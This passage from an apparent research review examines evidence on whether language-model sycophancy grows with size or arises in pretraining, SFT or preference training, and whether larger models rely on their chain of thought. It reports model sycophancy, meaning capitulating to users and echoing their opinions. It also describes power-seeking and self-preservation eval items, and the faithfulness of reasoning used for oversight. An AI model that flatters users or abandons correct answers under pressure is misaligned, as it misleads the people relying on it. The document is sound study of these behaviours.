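*Perturbation Probing* (2026) concludes that resistance grows with size across Qwen models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, but the models belong to three generations. On the study's measure of resistance, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 13.09, the Qwen3.5 model of the same size scored 6.42, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 13.72. Generation made far more difference than the step from 4 to 7 billion parameters. Within Qwen3.5, resistance rose from 2.59 at 2 billion parameters to 6.42 at 4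 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

There is also evidence in the opposite direction on hard problems. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) gave models wrong hints on difficult arithmetic questions, and the stronger models followed them more often. GPT-3.5 followed none of the wrong hints on the hard set, but 24 to 32% of those on easier questions. The study argues that a model needs some ability to turn a wrong hint into a plausible solution, and that GPT-3.5 lacked it on the hard set. This is another floor effect, in which a weak model may show zero sycophancy because it is incompetent. The study compares different models rather than a single family, and its analysis of how a frontier model fails covers only eight cases, so it is better evidence against a universal decline with size than for a universal rise.

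*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) cites the 2022 finding that sycophancy grows with model size when discussing why traces of sycophancy were strongest in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In its two Qwen models, however, the measured asymmetry fell from 6.3 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.3 at 7 billion. These figures describe how distinctly sycophancy shows up in a model's reasoning, which may not match how often the model is sycophantic.

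### The quality of the questions

The 2022 collection also contains questions about AI risk, including self-preservation and power-seeking. For example, a model may have to choose between checking its own code without supervision and keeping humans involved. Its answers only state what it would do, so even a perfect question may predict its actions poorly.

*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a post from a 2024 research training programme, examined this part of the collection, which contains 24,500 questions in 16 categories. People wrote about a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest. A model should answer both kinds similarly if they measure the same tendency, but the average gap between the two was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written power-seeking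 questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories.

A language model that graded all the questions for quality gave the model-written ones an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2, so the human-written questions are not necessarily better. Both groups contained missing questions or options, wrong answer keys, and scenarios irrelevant to the risk being tested. When a newer model wrote the questions, the gap in answers between the two groups fell to 2 or 3 points, but only after the model was steered towards the topics that people had written about. Much of the original gap may therefore come from differences in topic.

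This audit did not cover the sycophancy questions, whose fixed format leaves less room for such errors. It also used only closed models and did not vary size, so it can't show whether power-seeking or self-preservation would increase with size in an open suite. It does show why a replicator testing for such a trend should plot the human-written and model-written questions separately. Claude 3 Haiku appeared to seek power on one set and avoid it on the other, so a pooled score would have depended mainly on how many questions of each kind the test contained.

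## Finding the training stage at which sycophancy appears

A finished assistant has gone through several kinds of training, and its sycophancy score doesn't show which of them produced the behaviour. Some developers of open models release a checkpoint after each stage, so outsiders can measure the score step by step. For an assistant that goes through SFT and then DPO,

effect of preference training = score after DPO − score after SFT

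If the SFT checkpoint is already as sycophantic as the finished assistant, that model did not need preference training to become sycophantic. Preference training might still cause sycophancy in a model that lacked it, because the difference between the two scores measures only what preference training added to this SFT checkpoint.

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences. People tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so a reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the assistant learns to agree. In support of this view, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose in Anthropic's public preference data.

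Others think most of the behaviour appears before preference training. On this view, a base model learns from ordinary text to go along with claims in its prompt, and SFT then teaches it to respond like an obliging assistant. The 2022 results on Anthropic's base models support this, as do Google's results on PaLM models without RLHF.

### Separating influence from firmness

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each a base model with one or more assistants trained from it. They tested every training stage of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, and the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They asked multiple-choice questions from four datasets, first alone and then with an added line naming one option, such as "I think the answer is B".

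The usual measure is how often the answer changes. Yao and colleagues argue that this mixes how strongly the suggestion affects the model with how firmly the model held its answer. They separate the two with natural logarithms of the answer probabilities:

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

A gap of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and each additional unit, called a logit, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model's answer flips when the suggested option becomes the most likely one, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

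In the invented example below, a suggestion pushes two models equally far towards a wrong answer, multiplying the odds of that answer against every other option by 7.4 in both models.

| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, before | 60% | 96% |
| Suggested answer, before | 20% | 1% |
| Gap before | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Push | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gap after | −0.9 | 2.6 |
| Correct answer, after | 26% | 90% |
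| Suggested answer, after | 65% | 7% |
| Flip | Yes | No |

The suggestion influenced the assistant as much as the base model, but the assistant kept its answer because that answer had a larger lead over the suggested one. Counting changed answers would therefore make the assistant look robust and the base model sycophantic. The same lead would also keep the assistant from replacing a wrong answer with a correct suggestion.

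Real models differ in this way. Post-training, which covers everything after the base model, widened the typical gap between a model's first and second choices by a factor of 2 to 20, while accuracy rose by only a few points on most of the datasets. The post-trained models also flipped less often than their base models after a single suggestion, although the suggestions pushed them at least as much. Yao and colleagues therefore sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly into five equal groups by gap, and compared models where their gaps were similar.

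### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and most of the differences in deference between speakers and wordings were present before post-training. A professor's statement moved the base models more than a bare mention of the option, and an insistent user moved them more than a hesitant one. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons in five pairs of base and post-trained models on four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the difference had the same direction in both models of the pair.

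Much of this effect may come from the mention of an option rather than deference to anyone. The line "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, but it still made B more likely, with between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In base models, the professor's or the user's opinion added only about one logit to the effect of the bare mention, and the opinion of a stranger described as almost always wrong had about the same effect as the bare mention.

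Post-training then changed the size of these effects by different amounts, depending on the recipe. In the finished OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral assistants, the professor's or user's opinion shifted the answer by two to four logits more than a mention did. In the Llama lineage, including Tülu 3, the opinion's effect stayed roughly the same as in the base model. Pretraining therefore produces the effects and their order, but post-training adds much of their strength in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

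For OLMo 2, "pretraining" here includes midtraining, so the instruction data in that stage may have contributed to the base model's deference.

### Capitulation after an objection

The results were different when the model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This objection names no alternative answer, so a push toward one can't be calculated. Yao and colleagues instead counted how often models abandoned correct answers.

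The base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral mostly kept their answers. On MMLU, they abandoned at most 20% of answers in every firmness group except Qwen2.5's two least firm, and almost none in the firmest group. Base models abandoned answers more often on one dataset with only two options per question. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned answers more often than its base model at similar firmness, where the base model could be measured. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and 6% to 52% of their firmest.

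The effect of preference training on capitulation depended on the recipe. Tülu 3 capitulated most after SFT, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2 the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again at the final stage. The OLMo 2 base model has no rate for comparison because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Preference training was therefore not necessary for capitulation in Tülu 3, but it may have increased capitulation in OLMo 2.

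The effect was much larger when the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", the post-trained models switched to X on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. In most of these models, firm answers were not much less likely to change. All the OLMo 2 checkpoints after the base model changed all of their firmest answers. Qwen2.5's assistant was an exception and changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did.

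The contrast with base models is weaker here. Llama 3.1's base model also switched its answer on about half of the questions, regardless of how firmly it had held the original one. The finding that base models rarely capitulate comes from three models and applies to objections that name no alternative answer.

### Sycophancy scores at each stage

Yang and colleagues used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy at each training stage of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. SycEval challenges the model's answers to mathematics and medical questions, and the score here is the share of challenges that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The opinion benchmark uses the 2022 questions. ELEPHANT tests whether the model's advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

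| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
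| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

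The 92% figure overstates the case on the opinion questions, where a score of 50% is neutral. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint was 34.8 points above neutral and its DPO checkpoint was 42.0 points above, a ratio of 83%. By the original calculation, the base model would already score 78% as high as the DPO checkpoint, so a high ratio is weak evidence of how much SFT contributed.

The opinion rows also differ in which training stage raised the score. SmolLM3 scored 96.1% after midtraining, before SFT, so neither SFT nor preference training raised its score. In Tülu 3, SFT added 12.7 points and DPO another 7.2. OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came from RLVR after preference training. It is unclear why training on automatically checked answers would increase agreement with a user's opinions.

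Averages on the other benchmarks hide changes in opposite directions. On SycEval, the SFT checkpoint in each family had a lower sycophancy rate than its base model on mathematics questions and a higher one on medical questions. In Tülu 3, the mathematics rate fell from 54.6% to 27.6%, while the medical rate rose from 61.2% to 79.6%. In SmolLM3, midtraining cut the mathematics rate from 65.6% to 8.2%, and SFT then raised it to 37.0%.

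The ELEPHANT scores average four of the study's seven measures of validation, indirectness and framing. With all seven, Tülu 3's fall of 0.8 points after DPO becomes a rise of 1.5, and preference training raises sycophancy in five of the nine cases instead of four. The main reason is that DPO made Tülu 3 less direct with people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, raising its rate of indirect responses to their posts from 67.2% to 82.8%. SFT still affects sycophancy on this benchmark more than preference training does.

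### How judging and filtering affect the base scores

Base models do not reliably answer questions, so their scores depend more on the prompt and on which responses researchers keep. For the opinion questions, Yang and colleagues let each model write freely, used GPT-4o mini to classify whether the response sided with the user, and discarded responses without a clear stance.

Suppose a base model sides with the user on 43 of 100 questions, against the user on 17, and takes no clear stance on 40. Its score, which excludes the unclear answers, is 43 / 60, or 72%. If the model were forced to choose and split those 40 evenly, its score would be 63%. A base model may also continue the user's biography instead of answering, and a judge could mistake that for agreement.

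Another part of the same study provides a check that uses neither a judge nor a filter. Yang and colleagues calculated the probability of the two answer letters on 300 of the opinion questions, half with the user's view at A. The average probability of the agreeing letter, as a share of the two, was:

| Model | Base | Final |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 72% | 83% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 80% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 68% | 79% |

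These base models therefore lean towards the user's opinion, and filtering cannot have created the whole effect. The increase after pretraining is less certain, because it was 20 to 22 points with the judge but 11 points or less here, and zero for OLMo 3.

The two columns aren't fully comparable, because the base models had five worked examples in the prompt and the assistants had none. The assistants also gave only 33% to 60% of their total probability to the two letters. Even so, the base scores are well above the 50% or so that OpenAI's older base models scored on average probability. The worked examples and the assistant conversations in recent pretraining text might each explain some of this difference.

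Filtering removed more responses on ELEPHANT. A judge discarded incoherent and irrelevant responses, which left only 15% to 48% of those from the base models but over 90% of those from most later checkpoints. On advice questions, filtering raised the SmolLM3 base model's rate of emotional validation from 22.0% to 36.9%. SFT raised the rate to about 80% with or without filtering, so the increase isn't an artifact of the filter, though the filter makes it smaller.

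The SycEval scores for base models are the hardest to interpret. They suggest that base models capitulate more than assistants on average, the reverse of what Yao and colleagues found. Several differences in the test could explain this:

- **An alternative answer.** SycEval's rebuttals always name one, and some add an invented justification or citation. Yao and colleagues' basic objection names none.
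- **Position.** Half of the rebuttals come before the question in a fresh prompt. They test deference to a claim, which Yao and colleagues found in every base model.
- **The base-model prompt.** When a rebuttal follows the first answer, the base model's transcript ends with the words "Revised Answer:". A model trained to continue text may take this to mean that the answer should change. The assistants had no such label.
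- **Other errors.** Any change from correct to incorrect counts, even if the new answer is not the suggested one. A weak model that makes a fresh arithmetic mistake therefore looks sycophantic.

Yao and colleagues included a neutral second message, "Please give your final answer", to measure how often a model changes its answer without being challenged. The same control would help in a SycEval rerun. If a base model abandoned 40% of its correct answers after the neutral message and 60% after a rebuttal, only the additional 20 percentage points would be evidence of sycophancy.

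### When preference training increases sycophancy

A small average effect doesn't refute the theory that RLHF can amplify sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this should happen. They assume an ideal form of RLHF, which makes every response more likely by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For a prompt containing a false belief, their result can be written as

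new odds of agreeing = old odds × M(agree) / M(correct)

where M is the average of e^(k · reward) over the starting model's agreeing or correcting responses, and k is the strength of optimization. Agreement rises if M is larger for the agreeing responses. Under weak optimization, this reduces to whether agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can be enough.

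The effect of preference training also depends on how often the starting model agrees. Suppose that k is 1 and every agreeing response earns one more point than every correcting one, so the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 2.7. A model that agrees 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time, but one that starts at 92% would reach only 97%. If SFT has already made a model highly sycophantic, its agreement rate may therefore rise little between stage checkpoints, even when the preference data strongly favours agreement.

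To see how common this bias is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then drew several responses from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses scored higher on average and fell on the others. An assistant trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model.

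These experiments support the mechanism, but they don't imply that every recipe will increase sycophancy. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, and the theory assumes perfect optimization and unlimited preference data. Yang and colleagues found a mixture of increases and decreases, which is compatible with the theory.

The theory also suggests a more direct experiment. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward of agreeing responses would stop RLHF from increasing agreement while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. In the example above, the penalty would be one point. Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction, but a replicator could train two assistants from the same SFT checkpoint, one with the penalty and one without, and compare them. The experiment would need a reliable detector of agreement.

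### Whose preferences the open models learned

The approval argument is about human raters, but much of the open preference data appears to come from language models. One part of OLMo 3's preference set is labeled "llm_judged". Part of SmolLM3's preference set names two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, which probably wrote the better and worse responses respectively. If training with DPO on such data has only a small effect, that is weak evidence about RLHF on human choices.

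The influence of human approval may also enter through SFT. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the SFT data. An SFT checkpoint could inherit sycophancy that preference training had produced in another company's model. Researchers can't detect this by comparing the open model's checkpoints from each training stage.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They averaged the difference between a model's activations when its answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed, and used this "sycophancy direction" to score training examples. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets.

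This comparison is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. Some of the highest-scoring datasets contain ordinary mathematics problems about named people, with no opinion for the model to echo, so the direction may partly track tone or subject. DPO also trains on the difference between two responses, which a count of examples doesn't measure. The preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, as the approval argument predicts. In a separate set of human choices from Reddit, the preferred reply scored only slightly higher on average, and it scored higher in just 52% to 53% of pairs.

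Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, because such raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. Anthropic's crowdworkers both wrote prompts and rated responses in 2022, so its RLHF models might have learned more sycophancy from preferences than these open models did. However, the 2022 opinion results showed little effect of RLHF.

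### Why other stage studies disagree

Yao and colleagues discuss five other 2026 studies that seem to place the origin of sycophancy at different stages. Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that an internal direction associated with sycophancy appears very early in OLMo 3's pretraining and carries over to the finished assistant. The direction can exist long before it changes many answers, so this finding is compatible with sycophantic behaviour growing later. Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer and not harder to move, which matches the separation of gap from push.

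Gupta and colleagues inserted cues into prompts for base and instruction-tuned models from five families. They concluded that base models "barely cave" and that alignment tuning makes models susceptible. Yao and colleagues attributed the conflict to counting flips instead of measuring push. That explanation is incomplete, because in their own tests post-trained models flipped less often than base models after a single suggestion. Differences in the cues or models may also have contributed.

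Differences in measurement do not clearly explain the two remaining conflicts. Genadi and colleagues found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge, far more often than Yao and colleagues' base models did. The models Genadi and colleagues tested may have been less confident in their answers, or the conversation format may have mattered. Blank and colleagues found that capitulation grew mainly during preference training. At that stage, it rose somewhat in OLMo 2 but fell in Tülu 3, so the training recipe may plausibly explain the difference.

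### The untested role of size

In their main experiments, Yao et al. and Yang et al. both used models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. These experiments test how training stage affects sycophancy, but not the 2022 claim that sycophancy grows with model size.

Yao and colleagues also tested single suggestions on MMLU questions with larger models: Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 at four sizes from 7 to 72 billion. The push from a user's plain suggestion did not shrink as models grew. In the Qwen2.5 base models, it stayed between 1.4 and 2.8 logits. Larger base models were also little firmer in their answers than smaller ones, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was less firm than the 8-billion-parameter assistant.

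Those questions have right answers and the check did not include a second turn, so it did not test how opinion sycophancy or capitulation varies with model size. OLMo 2 has SFT and DPO checkpoints at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. A replicator could use them to measure the effect of each stage at every size and see whether the effect of preference training grows with size.

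## Rerunning the test of whether models rely on their chain of thought

People can use a model's chain of thought to check its answer only if the answer relies on that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues reported in 2023 that on most of their tasks this reliance weakened as models grew beyond 13 billion parameters. Their score shows a similar trend in Llama 2, but it follows accuracy so closely that it is weak evidence about reliance. On a task that models cannot do without writing out the steps, larger open models rely on those steps at least as much as smaller ones.

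### The four tests of 2023

Lanham and colleagues first tested their 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, which averaged four sentences, and altered them in four ways.

| Test | Change to the reasoning | Possible problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off after some sentence and ask for the answer | The model had already settled on its answer | Large differences between tasks |
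| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue | The same | Large differences between tasks |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with rows of dots | Extra computation helps, whatever the words are | Dots did not improve accuracy |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The wording carries hidden information | Accuracy stayed about the same |

For the first two tests, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the original reasoning remained, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the answer never changed. In the early-answering test, the area was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but only 0.02 on ARC-Easy. Reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of AQuA questions, but on fewer than 10% of the questions in three school science sets.

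A model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the model depended on it more than on any other task except AQuA. Lanham and colleagues also caution that reasoning written after a model has settled on its answer may still be faithful, so a high same-answer rate does not prove the reasoning is unfaithful.

### One score for every model size

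Repeating these tests at every model size would have taken too much compute, so Lanham and colleagues used the same-answer rate, which is the early-answering test with none of the reasoning kept. They justified this by noting that the rate predicted how the longer tests ranked the eight tasks.

That ranking came from the 175-billion-parameter model alone, so it doesn't show that the substitute tracks the other tests across sizes. Scores on different tests can also move in opposite directions within one model. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to do better on the adding-mistakes test raised its early-answering score by 0.050 but lowered its paraphrasing score by 0.058.

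The size study produced the V described earlier. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than any other size on all but AQuA and LogiQA. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, so Lanham and colleagues suspected that they could not yet use it. On their account, the largest models can often answer without it.

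They checked this explanation on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits. The same-answer rate rose with model size, and at any size it was higher on easier sums. The model wrote its answer instead of choosing a lettered option, so a preference for one letter could not affect the result.

The rise in the same-answer rate on addition problems may show little more than that larger models are better at mental arithmetic. Two wrong answers to a long sum rarely match, so nearly all matches must come from sums that the model solves both with and without reasoning. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 sums with reasoning. If it solves 300 without reasoning, its same-answer rate can hardly exceed 30%. If it solves 800, the rate must be at least 70%.

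### The 2024 rerun

Bentham and colleagues repeated the size study on the same eight benchmarks, with the same sampling settings, in three open families:

- **Llama 2**, the RLHF assistants with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.
- **FLAN-T5**, five models from 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, plus the 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2. Google had trained them on instructions but not on preferences.
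- **Pythia DPO**, the six preference-tuned models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The rerun used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 4 bits per parameter and FLAN-UL2 at 8 bits, because neither would otherwise fit on one graphics processor. The stated limit was 500 questions per benchmark, but the result tables list up to 13,985, and the number often differs between model sizes in the same family.

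They also varied the order of the answer options. In one version they kept the published order. In another they reordered the options once and used the new order both with and without reasoning. In a third, the order differed between the two conditions, so a model had to choose the same option under what was usually a different letter to count as giving the same answer. Averaging their printed same-answer rates over the eight benchmarks gives:

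| Model | Published order | Reordered once | Different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 98% | 99% | 23% |
| Pythia 160M | 82% | 99% | 23% |
| Pythia 410M | 88% | 85% | 25% |
| Pythia 1B | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 29% | 32% | 26% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 30% | 29% | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 58% | 48% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65% | 65% | 62% |

The V-shaped trend in Pythia appears only when the answer options are in their published order, where the average falls to 24% at 1 billion parameters and then rises by 6 points. When the options are reordered, the average keeps falling up to the largest model. With different orders, every Pythia model gives the same answer about as often as a random guesser would. These models score close to guessing on nearly all the benchmarks, not just ARC-Easy, so neither the fall nor the rise is much evidence of whether they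 use their reasoning.

On TruthfulQA, the low point at 1 billion parameters occurred because reasoning changed which letter the model tended to choose. The published order always puts the correct option at A, and the model chose A on 10% of questions without reasoning and 61% with it. Its same-answer rates of 7% on AQuA and 9% on LogiQA, far below what random guessing would give, suggest the same cause on those benchmarks.

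In Llama 2, the average rises from 7 to 13 billion parameters and again from 13 to 70 billion, and Bentham and colleagues conclude that inverse scaling begins below 7 billion. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 70-billion-parameter model on six of eight benchmarks, close to Anthropic's seven of eight. The direction of the trend above 13 billion parameters therefore reproduced reasonably well.

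The same-answer rate rises with model size less consistently on individual benchmarks than on average. With the options reordered once, it rises with each increase in size on only three benchmarks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA), which all contain science questions. On MMLU it falls from 63% at 13 billion parameters to 56% at 70 billion, although the larger model answered only 500 questions and the smaller one 3,760. The 13-billion-parameter model has the lowest rate on two benchmarks, and chance alone would put it lowest on two or three.

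The addition rerun used 2,000 problems for each combination of digit count and number of terms. The low point at 13 billion parameters in Llama 2 appeared for both two-digit and three-digit sums. If harder tasks moved the low point to larger models, it should have appeared at a larger size for three-digit sums. Bentham and colleagues note that three model sizes may be too few to show such a shift. They left out the other two families because they could not reliably extract the smaller models' answers.

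The FLAN-T5 results are hard to trust. On ARC-Easy in the published order, the 77-million, 2.85-billion and 11.3-billion-parameter models have identical accuracies and same-answer rates to two decimal places. The largest scores 28% on ARC-Easy, close to chance, but 91% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text. An error in running the models or copying the results seems likely, so the lack of a trend in this family means little.

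### Correcting for a favourite letter

Bentham and colleagues proposed a correction for letter preferences. They asked each question twice without reasoning, shuffled the options in between, and measured how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided:

normalized score = same-answer rate / shuffle agreement

Two invented models show what this does:

| | Same-answer rate | Shuffle agreement | Normalized score |
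|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-biased model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Capable model | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 |

The same-answer rate makes the letter-biased model appear to rely less on its reasoning than the capable model does, but normalization reverses the ranking. The normalized score can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage of answers. With four options, a model that always chooses by content still repeats a letter about a quarter of the time, because the option it picks sometimes lands in the same place. The highest possible score is therefore about 4.

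The tables in the 2024 paper report the uncorrected rate as a percentage, so the letter-biased model would appear there as 90. The paper shows normalized scores only in plots, and readers cannot calculate them from the tables because the tables omit shuffle agreement.

Normalization sharply lowered the scores of the smallest Pythia models relative to the others and made the V-shaped curve much shallower. Llama 2's scores still rose with size. Bias toward one answer letter therefore explains most of the high scores among weak models but not the rise among capable ones.

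### The dispute over accuracy

Bentham and colleagues then compared the scores with accuracy. A straight-line fit with accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the same-answer rate (R² = 0.025) and 74% of the variation in the normalized score (R² = 0.74). They concluded that the metric may simply be measuring accuracy.

The jump in R² from 0.025 to 0.74 is less striking than it looks. Very weak models have high same-answer rates because they repeat a letter, and very strong models have them because they are right both times. A straight line fits this V-shaped relationship badly, so R² can be near zero even when the same-answer rate depends heavily on accuracy.

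The denominator may also create part of the correlation. This is an inference from the formula, and Bentham and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and chooses A on all the others, and that reasoning never changes anything. After a shuffle, the model repeats its letter on every question it doesn't know, but on only a quarter of those it does. This gives

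shuffle agreement = (1 − k) + k/4

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

and, since the same-answer rate is always 1,

normalized score = 1 / (1.25 − accuracy)

| Share known | Accuracy | Same-answer rate | Shuffle agreement | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| One third | 50% | 100% | 75% | 1.33 |
| Two thirds | 75% | 100% | 50% | 2.00 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4.00 |

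The normalized score quadruples as accuracy rises, even though none of these models uses its reasoning. A model that chooses answers by their content seldom picks the same letter after the choices are shuffled, so its denominator is small and its score is large. The score would therefore correlate strongly with accuracy even if every model relied on its reasoning equally.

Bentham and colleagues' conclusion does not depend on the denominator, though. They also ran a version that gave the options in different orders with and without reasoning. It needed no division, and R² was even higher, at 0.862. In that version, Llama 2's average same-answer rates were 48%, 53% and 62% from the smallest model to the largest, and its average accuracies with reasoning were 47%, 53% and 62%.

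Much of this match follows from arithmetic. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time and repeats its answer a quarter of the time. A highly accurate model must usually repeat its answer, as the earlier ceiling calculation showed. Between these extremes, the same-answer rate has limited room to differ from accuracy.

Still, a correlation with accuracy doesn't refute Lanham and colleagues, because the rate should rise with capability if, as they hypothesize, capable models need their reasoning less. But the rate would also rise if a capable model followed its reasoning closely and reached the answer it would have given anyway. Bentham and colleagues add that such a model may hold in its weights the same facts it writes out in its reasoning. To separate these cases, a replicator has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too.

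### Editing a step when every step is known

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) is the most direct attempt to rerun the test across model sizes, with 25 open models from four families. The models track four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps and write down the full arrangement after each swap. Guessing gives the right final arrangement one time in 24.

Suppose the boxes hold B, A, C, D after the first swap, and Xin changes this line to D, A, C, B. The next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4. A model that relies on the written line continues with D, A, B, C. A model that ignores the line and works from the original problem writes B, A, D, C. The reliance score is the share of edited problems on which both the continuation and the final answer follow the edit.

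| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 base | 16% (0.6B) | 97% (14B) |
| Qwen3 assistant | 18% (0.6B) | 100% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 assistant | 27% (1B) | 98% (12B) |
| Llama 3 assistant | 7% (1B) | 73% (8B) |

By this measure, reliance rises with model size in every family, including Google's Gemma 3. It also correlates at 0.99 with how often a model correctly writes the steps before the edit. Xin therefore looked only at problems where the model had written those steps correctly on its own. Measured reliance still rose with size among the 12 more capable models outside the OLMo 2 family.

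That control does not fully separate reliance from ability, because the model must also carry out the swaps after the edit. A small model may accept the edited line, make a mistake two swaps later and count as not having followed it. The full breakdown of outcomes suggests that this happened often. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 models returned to the true sequence on only 3% to 4% of edited problems, and on most of the rest they reached neither the true nor the edited sequence. Among the runs that ended on one of those two sequences, about 80% to 86% followed the edit at 0.6 billion parameters, and close to 100% did at 14 billion. Small models seem to have relied on the written steps too, but often made mistakes in carrying them out.

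On this task, unlike the 2023 benchmarks, all the capable models scored at the level of guessing without written steps once a problem had four or more swaps. Direct answers improved with size only on two-swap problems, from 9% to 58% correct in the Qwen3 assistants. Xin argues that models depend on their reasoning when they need it to solve the task, and that the 2023 decline concerns questions that large models can answer directly. If so, the two results are compatible.

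From 4 billion parameters upward, the reliance scores of Qwen3's base models and assistants differed by at most 3 points, so models don't need post-training to rely on their chain of thought in this task. Compression to 4 bits lowered one 4-billion-parameter model's reliance score from 91% to 87%. Bentham and colleagues ran their 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 4 bits but not the two smaller ones, so compression might explain part of the difference they found at that size.

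OLMo 2 is a poor choice for this task. The released 7-billion-parameter model got the steps before the edit right on only 20% of problems, well short of the 50% that Xin required to call a model capable. When it did get them right, it followed the edit 30% of the time, about as often as similarly weak models from other families. The 1-billion-parameter checkpoints and the earlier 7-billion-parameter ones got those steps right on at most 3% of problems, too few for a useful estimate.

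### Varying what a model knows without varying its size

Resck, Sun and colleagues tested the explanation that models rely on reasoning when they cannot recall the answer (*The Reliance Hypothesis*, 2026). They gave four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters the same 1,347 exam questions in eight languages. A model is usually trained on far less text in Yoruba than in English, so it can recall less in Yoruba even though its size is the same.

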